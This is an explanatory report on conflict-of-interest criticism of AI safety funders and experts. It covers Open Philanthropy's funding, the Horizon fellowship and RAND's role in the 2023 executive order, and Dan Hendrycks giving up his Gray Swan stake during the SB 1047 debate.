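# How AI safety funders and experts responded to conflict-of-interest criticism

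## What the critics objected to and what remedies exist

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, in the worst case human extinction. A handful of donors pay for much of it. Some of those donors, and some of the experts they fund, have owned shares in AI companies or had close relatives running them. Since 2023, journalists, industry figures, academics and politicians have argued that such ties are conflicts of interest, and that the public should therefore discount warnings from these donors and experts. In response, several of the people and organisations criticised sold or gave away shares, published more about their funding, rewrote their rules, dropped causes, looked for other donors or, in one case, took a new name.

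### Who pays, and how the money connects to AI companies

The largest source of money for AI safety work is the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview with Tuna, reports that they have given away more than $5 billion across all causes through their foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures has no staff, and the couple rely on Open Philanthropy, which they co-founded and Tuna chairs, to investigate causes and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began as a project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Other donors also follow its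 advice, and they supplied over $200 million of the money in 2025.

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was small and, as Tuna recalls, most people considered the risks speculative. Its current programme has three parts. The first funds efforts to find out what the most capable AI systems can do, including tests for dangerous capabilities and journalism about AI. The second funds safeguards against the worst outcomes, including policy ideas from think tanks. The third helps people start careers in AI safety, including in government. Critics have objected to something in each part, because each uses one couple's money to support people whom the public expects to be independent.

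Much of this giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) notes that its followers came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Another of the movement's leading backers, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. His downfall hurt the movement's reputation and left its AI safety projects more dependent on Good Ventures.

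Many early employees of Anthropic came from the same movement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Seven former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Former employees cited by Nolan say the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion.

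Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted part of a New York Times article published the same day. The newspaper described Moskovitz as one of Anthropic's earliest investors, a nonvoting observer on its board and the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He and Tuna had moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped run it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz and Tuna, a couple, therefore fund much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies, once had a personal stake in one of them, and for years took advice on grants from Karnofsky.

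### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine has argued about conflicts of interest for decades because drug companies pay so many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, defined a conflict of interest in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence decisions about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional has a duty to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain, which can be money, advancement, recognition or favours for friends and family.

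The word "might" matters because, on the committee's account, a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. A finding of conflict is therefore a judgement about a person's situation, not an accusation against them, and the usual defence, "I would never let money affect my views", misses the point. Outsiders cannot see motives, and a serious attempt to uncover them would intrude on people's privacy. Asking people to judge the work and ignore the finances doesn't help much either, since most of those who rely on an expert cannot check the work, or cannot check it in time. Checking is especially hard for warnings about AI catastrophe, which nobody can test by waiting to see whether they come true.

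If a conflict of interest does not show that someone's judgement is biased, critics cannot use it to show that the person's warning is false. Moskovitz told The New York Times that AI "is moving too fast" and that Anthropic should slow down. Nolan found prominent safety researchers openly breaking with the company before its flotation, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks. These statements are some evidence that money has not stopped people from speaking out, although the ties remain.

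Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee would ask how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the person has, how much harm a distorted decision could do, and to whom the person answers. A large private foundation has little outside accountability, almost by design. Tuna considers it one of philanthropy's advantages that foundations need not justify themselves to voters or shareholders. She has a point, since that freedom lets a donor back unpopular research early, but by the committee's criteria it also makes any conflict more serious.

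Many policies distinguish actual conflicts from "perceived" ones. The committee disliked this contrast because it suggests that there is no real conflict until somebody misbehaves, and because it invites uninformed observers to treat mere suspicion as a charge. The word "apparent" is still useful for a tie that a reasonable outsider would take for a conflict, whether or not it could affect the judgement. An adviser who owns shares in a testing company and recommends compulsory testing has an actual conflict, even if the advice is honest. A researcher who does not know that her donor holds AI shares has only an apparent conflict, because the shares cannot sway her but a reader who learns of them will wonder whether they did.

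Both of those examples concern individuals. An institutional conflict arises from an organisation's own assets or income, or from the finances of its senior officials, as the Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) explains. A university that tests a drug while owning part of the company that makes it has such a conflict, even if no scientist on the trial owns a share. These conflicts are harder to police than individual ones. A dean can review a professor's consulting contract, but the officers who would review the university's investments may benefit when those investments do well.

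Auditing standards go further than medicine by requiring auditors to appear independent as well as be independent. GAO's *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, defines independence of mind as freedom from outside influence that compromises the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that nothing in the circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's judgement was compromised. This third party is an imaginary person with relevant skill and experience who weighs all the facts, including safeguards, so an auditor can meet the standard even if the most suspicious observer still has doubts.

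The US securities regulator applies a similar test to the auditors of listed companies. SEC (2021) requires independence "both in fact and in appearance", as judged by a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts. It also bans some ties outright, which avoids arguments about an auditor's character. For example, auditors on the engagement and their spouses may not own stock in the client. Neither set of rules binds foundations, think tanks or AI researchers, but they are a fair standard for anyone who asks the public to trust an outside check on a company.

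### Three charges that critics run together

Kevin Bass made one of the most sweeping criticisms in a September 2026 post on X, which called for a Congressional investigation of what he named the "Anthropic Network" (Bass, 2026). He alleged that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cannot judge Anthropic fairly because its funding depends on the value of Anthropic's shares. He also alleged that the same money pays for frightening journalism through the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI, and that the resulting fear helps Anthropic get rules that suit it. His factual claims are unverified. The post contains three separate complaints, which need different evidence and different remedies.

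One objection is that a person profits from the policy they recommend. To support this, a critic has to show that the person has a stake and explain how the policy would benefit them, which is often disputed. A slowdown of the kind Moskovitz asked for would seem to hurt Anthropic's shareholders. Bass would reply that talk of danger advertises the models and leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. Who benefits depends largely on the rule. A ban on training larger models would badly hurt Anthropic, whereas an expensive licence might mainly hurt its smaller competitors.

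A different complaint is that a funder decides who gets heard, which can be a problem even if nobody profits or says anything they do not believe. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the objection as partly that these fellows would draw lawmakers towards long-term risks and away from more immediate rules for technology firms. Any distortion would come from lawmakers hearing more from people whose views a rich donor finds persuasive, and less from people with no such donor.

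The third complaint is that an evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. The GAO's examples of threats to auditors' independence include heavy reliance on income from one client, a close relative in the client's senior management, unreasonable limits on the auditor's time, and the prospect of dismissal after an unwelcome report. An outside evaluator of AI models also depends on the company for access to the models, which the company can withdraw even when no money is involved.

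Bass overstates this last charge. He writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but the money he describes comes from a foundation whose assets depend on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic could not stop such a grant out of displeasure, and the grant would shrink only if the foundation's assets did. This makes METR less dependent on Anthropic than a fee would, though the securities regulator does count some indirect interests against an auditor when they are large enough. The GAO standards require auditors to be independent of the body they examine, which may not be the body that requested the examination. A foundation that commissions an evaluation is therefore not a problem in itself, but it becomes one if its own finances depend on the company's.

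### What each remedy can and cannot do

US federal ethics policy for government employees relies on disclosure, disqualification (which includes recusal, or staying out of a decision) and divestiture. The AI safety cases also include separating from the funder, seeking a wider range of donors, and leaving a field altogether.

Disclosure comes first because the other remedies can't start without it. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, from the same 2009 study, calls it essential but insufficient. Disclosure reveals a tie but doesn't remove it. In two sets of psychology experiments that the committee reviewed, disclosing a conflict benefited the people giving advice and harmed the people receiving it, although the experimenters claimed only that this can happen. In two randomised studies, journal readers found research less believable once they learned that its authors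 worked for a company or held shares in one. For all three charges, disclosure lets outsiders allow for possible bias, but they still don't know how much to allow. It also doesn't help people whose views a funder passed over.

Recusal suits cases where one person has a conflict of interest over one decision. For example, a grant officer whose spouse works for an AI company can leave grants that affect the company to a colleague. If the institution itself owns shares in the company, every colleague has the same conflict, and the nearest equivalent to recusal is to let another institution decide. Recusal is hardly possible for a public expert whose job is to advise on AI policy, because it would mean giving up the job.

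Divestment is the strongest answer to the charge of personal profit, provided the owner really gives up the stake. Under the securities regulator's rules, if an auditor controls a fund or takes part in its investment decisions, the fund's shares in a client count as the auditor's own. By that standard, giving shares to a charity ends the donor's chance to profit from them, but it ends the conflict only if the donor also gives up control of them. Divestment does little to answer the other two charges. A billionaire who sells every AI share still has as much money to decide who gets heard, and an evaluator who owns no stock may still need the company's fees or permission.

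Separating grantees from their funder addresses the concern about control. American medical schools and universities have adopted the principle that the people who decide on research should not also manage the money. In one survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, 94 percent of respondents had separated research from investment management. The American College of Physicians holds that teaching institutions may not accept support that gives a company influence over speakers or content. Such arrangements protect what a grantee says from the donor's influence, but they don't change the donor's earlier choice of which grantee to support. An evaluator can go further and refuse the company's money, which answers the charge of financial dependence but not the worry about access.

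Having more donors reduces the power of any one of them. The Society for General Internal Medicine, an association of American doctors, applied this idea in 2006 by capping outside funding at 33 percent of its operating budget, with at most 10 percent from all health-related companies combined and 5 percent from any single company. Such limits can be expensive. The American Academy of Family Physicians considered giving up industry money but decided to keep it. About 42 percent of its projected income came from drug companies, and replacing all industry funding would have raised each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000.

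In AI safety, the difficulty is where new donors would come from. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price, and many of the company's employees are now rich enough to become donors too. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. A nonprofit that replaced half of its Good Ventures grant with gifts from Anthropic staff would rely less on the couple behind Good Ventures, which would help it answer the charge that a single funder decides who gets heard. But it would also rely more on money from one company, and if it evaluated AI models, critics would have more reason to question its independence.

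The most drastic of these remedies is for a donor to stop funding the field. The donor then no longer decides who gets heard in it. But if few others will pay, leaving silences people just as refusing to fund them would have, so the donor is still using the power that critics complained about. Leaving also doesn't remove any conflict of interest from shares the donor still owns.

None of these steps removes bias that comes from a person's beliefs, which can't be given up the way shares can be sold or a grant refused. The GAO standards list political, ideological and social convictions, including those that come from loyalty to a group, as a threat to an auditor's objectivity. Some of the hostility to effective altruism reflects a similar concern that its members think alike and hire one another. Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money partly because it is easier to measure.

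### The cases in order of date

- **October 2023:** Politico reports on AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies whose salaries Open Philanthropy funds; scrutiny of the think tank RAND follows.
- **June 2024:** Good Ventures narrows the range of causes it will fund.
- **July 2024:** Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, announces that he is giving up his stake in Gray Swan, an AI security company.
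- **January 2025:** Epoch AI, a research group, faces criticism for late disclosure of OpenAI's funding of its mathematics benchmark; the Tarbell Center later faces questions about its own donors.
- **Early 2025:** Moskovitz and Tuna transfer their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit that their spokesman declines to name.
- **November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and presents itself as an adviser to many donors.
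- **September 2026:** Bass accuses METR of depending on Anthropic's success, amid a wider argument about who may act as an outside evaluator.

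## The Horizon fellowship and RAND after the 2023 Politico reports

The first of these disputes began on 13 October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. According to the article, Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before.

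Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees with significant influence over AI rules. At least two Horizon fellows attended the senators' closed-door meeting with technology executives that September.

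### How a placement works

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview published seven weeks after the Politico article. Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that Horizon attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

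Horizon leaves the choice of work to the fellow and the host. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) describes the same arrangement for new applicants, with Horizon paying the salary and the host supervising and directing the work.

Politico named the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described the Act more narrowly in a July 2024 letter to the commerce secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that it lets nonprofits, universities and other organisations temporarily place employees at federal agencies and pay their salaries. He added that agencies need not report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, which makes them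 hard for outsiders to count.

Organisations that lend employees to the government are sometimes reimbursed. Georgetown University kept paying Benjamin Buchanan, an AI policy scholar, while he worked in the Biden White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Horizon's fellows, by contrast, arrive "fully-funded", according to the 2026 notice posted by Rutgers, so Horizon's donors pay for their time and the offices that host them get it for free.

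Offices accept the gift because they have few technical staff of their own. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that less than 1 percent of AI PhD graduates enter government. It also quotes Cruz, who later became one of the programme's fiercest critics, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices needed in-house experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

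### What the critics said and how Horizon answered

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, including biased decisions, misinformation and intrusions on privacy. She also argued that a licensing regime would entrench the dominant companies because only a few companies could cope with it. Politico noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies likely to benefit, had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy.

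Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the companies rich enough to build them and leave start-ups alone. Either he or Raji could be right, since a licence that applies only to very large models spares small firms today but makes it harder for them to become large ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees backed licensing to please both companies. It doesn't refute Raji, though, because her argument was about what a licence would do, whatever its supporters intended.

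Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the fellowship itself. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's own website said that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That was imprecise, since a foundation was paying and most of its money came from Facebook shares. But Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, so a reasonable outsider who knew this would see at least an apparent conflict.

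Stretton's remedy amounts to recusal by subject. Applied strictly, it would have kept Horizon's AI fellows from working on AI bills, where offices most needed their help.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to mask its own role, and compared this to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a supposedly independent foundation. Lazzaro, relaying the story in Fortune, went too far in calling the influence covert, since Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's own website and Open Philanthropy described the programme on its site. The two organisations were less open about the money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant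 of nearly $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

Both men defended the fellowship mainly by stressing its independence from Open Philanthropy. Levine said that Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, until they had their own legal entity. Even during that period, he said, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon had no policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk.

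Politico found a document that complicates this account. In a description of the fellowship that it last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's founders, then working as consultants, may have written the description. Even so, stating such an interest can affect who joins without any screening, because people who think the risks are imaginary are less likely to apply.

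Some later evidence suggests that the fellows do not all think alike. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner, for its late 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and on export controls for AI chips. Some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. This weakens the charge that Horizon trains people to repeat a donor's line, but it does less to address Raji's complaint about attention. She said that civil rights groups, which held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, could not match the money or coordination of the network around Open Philanthropy.

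### RAND and the executive order

The October article also covered RAND, a large think tank that does much of its research for the US government. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. In September he had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees who help choose the company's directors.

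In the same month as the first grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Alstott had asked for this because the plan was unfinished.

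Hiday also said that RAND had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis", and that the grants did not affect its recommendations. He said that RAND had reviewed whether Matheny's seat on the trust created a conflict of interest, and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company. Guidelines like these don't limit a donor's choice of what to fund, and they offer less assurance about a proposal that an employee circulates privately and says is not RAND's.

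Other think tanks gave similar answers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded, had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy since 2019, nearly all its funding. Its spokeswoman said that it had complete discretion over its projects and recommendations, and pointed out that some of its researchers emphasised present-day harms.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing certain powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and required companies to disclose any very large computing clusters they had. In December, Politico published a second article, about RAND's role in the order. Cruz summarised the article in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Politico reported that Alstott and other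 RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

Matheny had been less modest at an internal meeting shortly before the signing, where he said that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. The overlap could mean that RAND wrote much of the text, but it could also mean that the White House already agreed with RAND. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House under Biden.

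Providing drafts to governments is part of a think tank's job, so the drafting alone was not a scandal. The harder question was whether White House officials knew who funded RAND's AI work and took that into account. Given Matheny's past, his former colleagues probably knew, but the public did not when the order came out.

### What Congress asked

The first formal challenge came on 14 December 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up a new AI Safety Institute. According to another Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they objected that NIST was planning research grants without announcing a competition. They also complained that AI safety research often lacked evidence and peer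 review, and cited a RAND report on biosecurity as an example. No grantee was named in the letter, but two unnamed sources told the reporter that RAND was one. RAND did not respond to questions about it.

The committee members' criticism was more careful than most because it did not depend on showing that Open Philanthropy's money had biased anyone. An agency is at fault if it skips an open competition or relies on unreviewed research, whoever funded the work. The members' letter may also have had some effect. According to the committee's Republican spokeswoman, NIST staff had said on 2 November that they intended to make two grants, without any apparent competition. After the letter, NIST said it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not decided anything.

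Cruz opened a wider inquiry in July 2024. In letters quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*, he asked four agencies about outside staff who had worked on the executive order. He asked the Commerce Department for each person's name, title, office and AI-related work, and any written agreement behind the placement. Full answers from the agencies would have met much of Skaggs's demand for disclosure. In September he asked RAND to explain its role in the order, list everyone who had worked on it, and identify staff paid by another organisation since January 2021.

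His requests were more useful than his accusations. In the letter to RAND, he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company owns or runs it. He spent much of the letter accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media, which has little to do with who funds AI research.

Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of Anthropic's trustees, which was out of date. Anthropic's notice about the trust says Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to pre-empt potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure was the closest thing to a direct response among the steps that followed Politico's reports. It ended his formal role at Anthropic, but RAND gave up little and the Open Philanthropy grants stayed in place. He left in the same month as the second article, but the notice doesn't mention the press, so the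 reports may not have prompted his departure.

### The comparison with other technology money

Although Cruz's inquiry was about technology companies paying government staff, his two main examples were rich individuals, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid some staff of the White House science office in Biden's first years. One of them, Marc Aidinoff, later became the office's chief of staff. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) pointed out that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies while the office was helping to shape AI policy.

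Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt. But Cruz described the people Schmidt funded as his associates, whereas Horizon takes applications from strangers and lets the host choose. Horizon's reach is wider, though, because it places people in many offices and in both branches of government.

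The two donors' money also supported different agendas. Cruz complained that the science office with Schmidt-funded staff was working on algorithmic discrimination, one of the present-day harms that Raji wanted Congress to take up. If technology billionaires paid for staff on both sides of the argument over which AI risks matter most, critics can't infer a fellow's agenda from that funding alone.

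A company that paid a Senate aide directly would have a clearer conflict of interest than either man's charity, because the aide could help write rules that bind the company. Horizon avoids that conflict by refusing corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). The policy doesn't cover wealthy individuals who own shares in AI companies or stop former company employees from becoming fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some people who had worked at large AI companies were quite critical of them because of what they had seen there.

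Participants usually defend such arrangements as legal, common and controlled by the host. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also support technology fellows in Congress. These answers show that the practice is normal, but they don't show that it is free of conflicts. The comparison groups also have financial ties to Horizon. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database entry on its grants, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to the association.

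### What changed at Horizon

Horizon changed in several ways after the first article, but there is no good evidence that the criticism caused any of them.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants sought | August 2022: people who share Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, among others | July 2026: people who want to work on hard problems in technology policy |
| Donors named | November 2023: Open Philanthropy, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation | 2024: the Packard Foundation as well |
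| Who sets a fellow's work | November 2023: fellow and host | July 2026: host |
| Matheny's role | September 2024: board member | Late 2025: former advisory board member |
| Size | October 2023: more than a dozen AI fellows in post | 2025: 27 fellows in one year's intake |

The phrase about catastrophic risks in Horizon's description of its applicants was already gone from its fellowship page when Politico published. The article therefore can't have prompted the change, though the reporter's questions might have. If they did, this would be the most revealing change, because it bears directly on the charge that Horizon selected fellows for their ideology.

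Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon had always planned to have several donors, with Open Philanthropy as one of them. This was a convenient thing to say after the criticism, but a new nonprofit has obvious reasons to seek more donors anyway. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 99 percent of the grants listed for that year, which suggests Horizon was still far from that goal. In 2024, the Packard Foundation gave $75,000 and the Amado Foundation gave $15,000. Adding small donors like these can make an organisation look less dependent on its main donor than it is.

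The 99 percent figure is not the exact share of Horizon's income that came from Open Philanthropy. Cause IQ lists Horizon's total 2023 contributions as $3.9 million, much less than the Good Ventures grant alone, perhaps because Horizon's accounts assign part of a multi-year grant to another year. The largest gift listed for 2022 is $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many wealthy technology donors. The listing does not identify the original donor. Horizon could settle the question by publishing the share, as Politico in effect asked it to do in 2023.

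One Horizon rule does address donor influence. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. He didn't say when Horizon adopted the rule, so it may predate the criticism. The rule still lets Horizon accept general support from a donor who asks for nothing, even if Horizon could not survive without the gift. A cap on any one donor's share, like the one the American doctors' association adopted in 2006, would have addressed that dependence, but it would have been very hard for Horizon to meet while nearly all its listed grants came from one foundation.

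Horizon did not adopt Stretton's proposal, judging by its fellows' later work. The Washington Examiner found profiles on Horizon's site of a fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Many effective altruists favour such controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Horizon repeated its 2023 defence that it takes no policy positions and that the host decides what a fellow does.

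The changes to Horizon's board could also be ordinary turnover. Matheny's departure removed a link between Horizon, RAND and, until he left its trust, Anthropic. The other members were not all Democrats, since Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, a technology official in Trump's first administration and later his science adviser. Once Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, any organisation placing staff in government had reason to build relationships with them. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

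The programme also kept growing. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records the 2025 intake of 27 as the largest up to then, and in 2026 Horizon was recruiting again, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. The criticism evidently did not deter enough hosts to stop the expansion, but critics kept using it. The Washington Examiner reprinted Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry's "staffers" two years later, and in April 2026 it made a similar case against Matheny and Buchanan.

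## Dan Hendrycks gives up his stake in Gray Swan

In July 2024, critics alleged that Dan Hendrycks stood to make money from a law he was promoting. About a week later, he agreed to give up his shares in Gray Swan. The charge was more personal than the complaints about Horizon and RAND, which concerned a donor's influence over other people.

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after earning a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. The center is best known for a May 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TIME reported that more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it. The center's lobbying arm was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer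 Protection (2024). The bill covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, assess whether each model could cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor.

Opponents were already attacking the center over its donors. On 15 July, Fortune (2024) reported that Open Philanthropy funded the center and that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had mocked the bill's links to effective altruism. The next day, Gray Swan, an AI security company Hendrycks had co-founded, launched publicly. One of its first products was Shade, a tool that automatically attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

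### The allegation

Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, argued on 19 July that Hendrycks's center had set up a lobbying arm after Wiener got in touch, that the lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name", and that the bill would create a market for the products of Hendrycks's company. The claim about authorship went further than the evidence. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast that the lobbying arm gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. But Hendrycks had clearly promoted the bill, defending it online and testifying for it to a legislative committee on 2 July.

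The timing of that testimony is awkward for him because Gray Swan was still operating in secret, and legislators would have had little chance of knowing about his stake unless he told them.

Hendrycks had answered the charge on X before the article came out. He wrote that the bill's audits were like those done by the accounting firm PwC, which check whether a company did what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer such audits, and that as an adviser he was not involved in any such effort. Pirate Wires replied that an accounting firm would need data to audit, and that a tool like Shade could supply it. It also noted that Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

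### What the bill would have required

Hendrycks was mostly right about the audits. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was current at the time, required a yearly audit of compliance from 1 January 2028. The auditor would assess the steps the developer had taken to comply, list any failures and examine internal controls, such as whether senior staff were responsible for compliance. An accounting firm could do most of that. But the audit also covered a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an auditor probably couldn't check compliance with that ban without judging whether the testing was good enough.

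Pirate Wires had a better point about testing. Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. Its safety protocol had to identify specific tests, and its yearly certification had to describe the testing and give contact details for any third parties it had relied on. A developer could do all this in-house or buy Shade. These duties had no delayed start date, so Gray Swan might have gained customers for its testing tools years before the first compulsory audit.

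The gain might have been small. Few developers spend $100 million on training a model, and the Assembly committee thought the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that those companies already claimed to follow. Hendrycks still had an actual conflict of interest, because a supplier benefits when the law stops its customers from cancelling. *Fortune* later overstated the link. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, summarised the critics as alleging that the bill would make companies use auditing tools, but the bill required audits and tests without requiring anyone to buy a tool.

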